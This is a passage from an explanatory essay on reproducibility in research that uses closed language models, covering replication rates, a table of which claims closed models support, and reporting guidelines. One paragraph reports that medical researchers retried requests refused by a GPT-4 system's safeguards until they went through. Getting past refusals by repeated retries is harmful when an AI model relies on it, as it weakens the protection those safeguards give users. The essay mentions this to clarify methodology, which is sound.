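The last column is not a sound basis for ranking these fields, because the studies repeated earlier work in different ways. A psychologist who reruns an analysis uses answers that volunteers gave years ago, which can't change. The Open Science Collaboration recruited new volunteers, so its results could differ because the original finding was a fluke, because the new volunteers were different, or by chance. Angermeir and colleagues acknowledge that their work falls between the two. They used the original code but had to collect new replies, and they often could not be sure that these came from the model originally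 studied.

Measured replication rates depend about as much on the definition of success as on the kind of study. The SCORE team applied 13 definitions to its replications and got rates from 29 to 75 per cent. López-Nicolás (2026) found in *Evaluation of replication success* that one original study and one replication of typical size often provide too little information to tell whether the finding replicated, whichever definition one uses. The projects also chose their papers differently. SCORE replicated only positive findings, which tend to shrink on a second attempt, while Angermeir and colleagues could rerun only studies with working code.

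It does seem fair to compare how often papers shared their materials or data. About a quarter of the software papers that used OpenAI's models had materials that looked complete, and about a quarter of the SCORE papers had available data. The software figure is slightly high because the team chose seven of the papers for their badges. Researchers were failing to share materials long before they experimented on language models, and they seem to have carried the habit over.

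Language-model researchers could easily copy psychologists' main protection, which is to keep the subject's answers. If the translation researchers had published every program GPT-4 wrote, along with their tests, anyone could still check the figure of 79.9 per cent today. The check would reveal any mistake in the counting, though not whether GPT-4 would do as well again. Such checks are becoming easier. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models reanalysed the data from 180 published studies. They produced a usable estimate for 169 and reached the original conclusion in 80 per cent of those. In the studies that people had also reanalysed, the models reached the original conclusion 95 per cent of the time and the people 83 per cent. An AI system may also be able to repair a broken script, but it can't restore a model that a company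 has shut down.

### Which claims a closed model can support

A study may still support some claims even if nobody can repeat it. Michaelov and colleagues group claims by what a researcher wants to infer, and consider whether a closed model is enough to support each kind. The table puts their categories in plainer words.

| Claim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A system did this at least once | Enough | Enough |
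| Here is a solution that others can check | Enough | Enough |
| The model performs this well, or behaves this way | Only if the version is fixed and stays available | Enough |
| One model does better than another | Only if, in addition, the researcher can separate the model from the product around it | Enough |
| This is why the model behaves this way, judging from its behaviour | Only if, in addition, the company reveals enough information, such as probabilities | Enough |
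| This is the mechanism inside the model | Not enough | Sometimes; may also require training data or code |

To meet the condition in the third row, a company must let users specify an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable time and give trustworthy assurances that it does both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does all this, though OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the outputs of a dated snapshot. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test that promise, but too few of the papers had specified a snapshot.

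The translation study contains several kinds of claim. Each program that GPT-4 translated correctly is a solution others can check, and it still works even though the model is no longer available. The success rate of 79.9 per cent is a claim about the model's performance, and reruns gave a figure closer to 50. The paper also compared seven models, so it had to meet the stricter condition in the fourth row as well. Readers can use the working programs without relying on the published success rate.

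Closed models are "enough" for both of the first two rows, but the results deserve different amounts of trust. Anyone can check a translated program by running it. But suppose a researcher publishes a transcript in which a model tells a self-described nurse a lethal dose. If the company has retired the model, readers have to take the researcher's word that the transcript is genuine and that no earlier instructions have been cut from it. Even a genuine transcript shows only that the service produced that reply. Because of the credit assignment problem, it doesn't necessarily show that the network inside the service can produce it alone.

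Medical studies often make claims from the lower rows with evidence that fits the upper ones. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* tested a system built on GPT-4 with 20 cancer cases. Access limits at the time allowed the researchers to run each case only once, and when the safeguards refused a request, they started again until it went through. The results are good evidence that the system could handle such cases, but weaker evidence of how often it would, particularly for a doctor who gives up after the first refusal. The researchers warn that OpenAI might change or retire the model, but they expect the results to hold for other leading models. They may be right, since newer models are generally more capable, but the code-summary study's finding reversed on what was probably a newer version.

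*Performance of large language models in prescription review* tracks versions more carefully. The researchers compared five services popular in China, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, between 8 and 10 April 2026. They recorded a version for each and checked the companies' release logs to confirm that none had changed. Such logs list only the changes a company chooses to announce, and would not have revealed the bugs that degraded Claude in August 2025. The researchers also used the public websites with internet access on, so they were comparing whole products rather than language models.

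### People as the subjects

Closed models can still be useful for studying the people who use them. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, while a control group talked with it about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and most of that effect remained two months later. Michaelov and colleagues cite this study among those of closed models that have produced valuable insights.

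In this study, the volunteers are the subjects and GPT-4 Turbo is the treatment. The sample contains more than 2,000 individuals, whereas a thousand replies from one model all come from a single subject. Random assignment shows that the conversations changed people's minds, whatever filters or other software the service contained. But like a trial of a drug with a secret recipe, the study can't show which part of the treatment was responsible or whether it will still work after its maker changes it. Researchers can partly address the first problem by saving the conversations, looking for the arguments that persuaded people, and testing those arguments on new volunteers without any AI.

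Even in this kind of research, some findings become outdated sooner than others. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability* tested whether chatbots could make German medical websites easier to understand. Commercial products were a sensible choice because the study was meant to reflect the experience of ordinary users, who don't write elaborate prompts or adjust the temperature. But according to the paper, the exact versions tested are no longer available. A finding about how well a particular chatbot simplifies a text is mostly about that chatbot, whereas a finding that people can be talked out of a conspiracy theory is partly about people and may well remain useful after the model is gone.

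The bottom row of the table applies only to researchers outside the company that developed the model. Claude is a closed model, but Anthropic's own researchers can examine its internals, which allowed them to give an account of how it plans its rhymes.

### Guidelines, and whether researchers follow them

In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) recommend that psychologists give priority to open models and standardise what their papers report. In July 2026, more than 70 researchers published an agreed list of what to report, *A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues).

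Software engineering researchers have more detailed guidelines. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) set out eight, and distinguish what researchers must do from what they should do. They ask researchers to report the model's version and settings, the prompts, the rest of the system, and logs of the interactions. They also ask them to check the model's output against human judgement, include an open model as a baseline, and state the study's limitations.

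The open baseline would be especially useful for rerunning a study. Suppose the translation researchers had published a success rate for an open-weight model alongside the one for GPT-4. If a second team got the same rate for the open model but a much lower one for GPT-4, the cause would probably be GPT-4 rather than the programming languages or the tests. If both rates fell, the second team should check its own installation first. Biologists use a reference sample in the same way to check that an instrument still works. About half of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined had no comparison with an open model.

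Michaelov and colleagues offer a shorter checklist. The first question is whether a paper makes any claim beyond what one system did at one time. If it does, the researcher has to say whether the system is identified, stable and available to others, and whether enough is known about it to support the claim. A model reached through a chat window or an API generally fails the stability test. Researchers can still use one, but they have to justify the choice, for example by explaining that they are studying how people use that product. Reviewers should be able to reject a paper that lacks this justification.

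The newest checklists are too recent to judge, and the record of older ones is discouraging. TRIPOD is a reporting standard for medical prediction models, whether or not they use AI. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* found that six of 140 studies cited it. One of the journals, *European Radiology*, recommended TRIPOD in its instructions to authors, but only 4 of its 96 papers cited it. The median study met 57 per cent of the requirements. The only study that published a completed checklist met 52 per cent.

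Badges and advance plans have similar weaknesses. ACM awards a "reusable" badge to papers whose materials reviewers have found complete and working. When Angermeir and colleagues tried these materials a year later, about half no longer met the requirements, or perhaps never had. In the psychology articles that Brodeur and colleagues studied, three quarters of the reports concerned work with a preregistered plan, which commits researchers to their methods in advance. Researchers departed from 42 of those 50 plans and disclosed none of the changes in 17 cases.

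Sharing usable materials has a better record. The SCORE team precisely reproduced the results of 77 per cent of papers that shared both data and code, but only 11 per cent of those whose data it had to rebuild from public sources. Brodeur and colleagues found that 14 of the 16 packages with clear instructions were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with about half of the rest. Careful researchers probably write clearer instructions and also make fewer mistakes, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Journals can at least require the files before they accept a paper. For a study of a closed model, the most important file is the one containing the model's replies.
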